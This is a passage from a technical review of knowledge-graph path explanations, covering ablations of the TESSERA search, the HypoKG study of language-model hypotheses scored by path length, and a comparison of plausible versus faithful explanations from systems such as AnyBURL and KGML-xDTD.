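The ablations are more informative because they include measurements of the explanations' structure. When Jakhar and colleagues replaced the language model's prior with equal probabilities, the search returned about 2.5 times as many paths, and the share of paths made up only of protein interactions rose from 13% to 39%. Protein interactions are 84% of the edges in this graph, so a search with little guidance tends to move from one protein to another, much as the agents seemed to do on MoA-net. Replacing the scorer with a measure of closeness to the disease lowered all five ratings, and replacing both components lowered them much further.

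These results show that the language models guide the search, but not where their guidance comes from. Benazepril's mechanism is described in pharmacology textbooks, and a model trained on descriptions of it can pick out the right edges. A test on fifteen known treatments can't show whether TESSERA would do as well with a new compound.

### Path length and grounding

A longer path includes more biological detail but also has more steps that could be weak. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) tested how well language models use such paths. For each of 550 paths from enzyme-related entities to rare diseases, they asked six models to write a testable hypothesis about the connection. The prompts included the starting entity alone, both endpoints, or the full path. Other language models then rated each hypothesis on five criteria, for a total score of 5 to 25.

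Okonkwo and colleagues measured complexity by counting crossings, which are steps between different kinds of data, such as from an enzyme to a metabolic pathway. The table gives average total scores, using the first of their two prompts for the full path.

| Crossings | Starting entity only | Both endpoints | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.40 | 16.67 | 15.43 |
| 4 | 12.00 | 16.53 | 17.81 |
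| 5 | 12.46 | 16.70 | 14.79 |
| 6 | 12.53 | 16.36 | 15.14 |
| 7 | 12.51 | 16.87 | 14.09 |
| 8 | 12.67 | 16.00 | 14.67 |
| 9 | 13.00 | 17.33 | 14.17 |

The full path helped most at four crossings, the only point where it beat the endpoints alone. With longer paths, the models often focused on one strong step and ignored the starting entity or the disease. However, the correlation between the number of crossings and the gain over the starting entity alone was weak (−0.22, or about 5% of the variation). A path's content may also matter more than its length. In TESSERA's ablation, the language model's prior made paths longer on average, but the judges rated them more coherent.

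The total score also mixes grounding with qualities such as novelty. One criterion, evidence proportionality, measures whether the evidence supplied justifies the strength of the claim. On this criterion, the model scored 2.81 out of 5 when given the full path and 2.58 when given only the endpoints, although the endpoints had the higher total. The gap was much larger, at 3.48 against 2.11, when three specialists rated 55 of the connections without knowing which information the model was given. General quality ratings can therefore favour a fluent mechanism that goes beyond its evidence.

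Okonkwo and colleagues also shuffled the intermediate steps but kept the endpoints fixed. Evidence proportionality fell from 2.81 to 2.01, while novelty hardly changed. This suggests that most of the models used the order of the steps, though the judges may also have found less support for any claim in a jumbled path.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The table gives an example of each combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

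| | Faithful | Not faithful, or not shown to be |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AnyBURL predicts a musician's instrument from their occupation | KGML-xDTD displays a sensible path for a treatment that a random forest predicted |
| Implausible | AnyBURL predicts that a producer's spouse is in the film | BioMistral-7B proposes a weak mechanism and takes little notice of the path it was given |

Both AnyBURL examples are faithful because Lv and colleagues ran the program with the maximum method, so the strongest rule shows how the prediction was actually calculated, apart from any ties. The rule about spouses correctly places Rani Mukherjee in the cast of *Veer-Zaara*, which her husband, Aditya Chopra, produced, but the annotators still gave that path 0. Such an explanation is useful because it shows the reader that the system got the right answer for a bad reason.

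KGML-xDTD gives risperidone an 89% probability of treating Huntington's disease and displays paths through dopamine and serotonin receptors. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that these receptors are involved in depression, a common symptom of the disease. But a separate agent found these paths, so they may not reflect how the random forest calculated the probability. The same doubt applies to the anime rule for *Porco Rosso*, because deleting the fact it relied on didn't change the ranking.

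The last cell has no clean example, because BioMistral-7B wrote hypotheses rather than explaining predictions. Its hypotheses averaged about 10 out of 25 when it was given the full path. Under one of the two full-path prompts, shuffling the path lowered its evidence score by only 0.02, so the mechanism it wrote apparently depended little on the order of the steps.

PoLo's side-effect path doesn't fit in a single column, because it faithfully records the agent's walk but probably not what shaped the agent's training.
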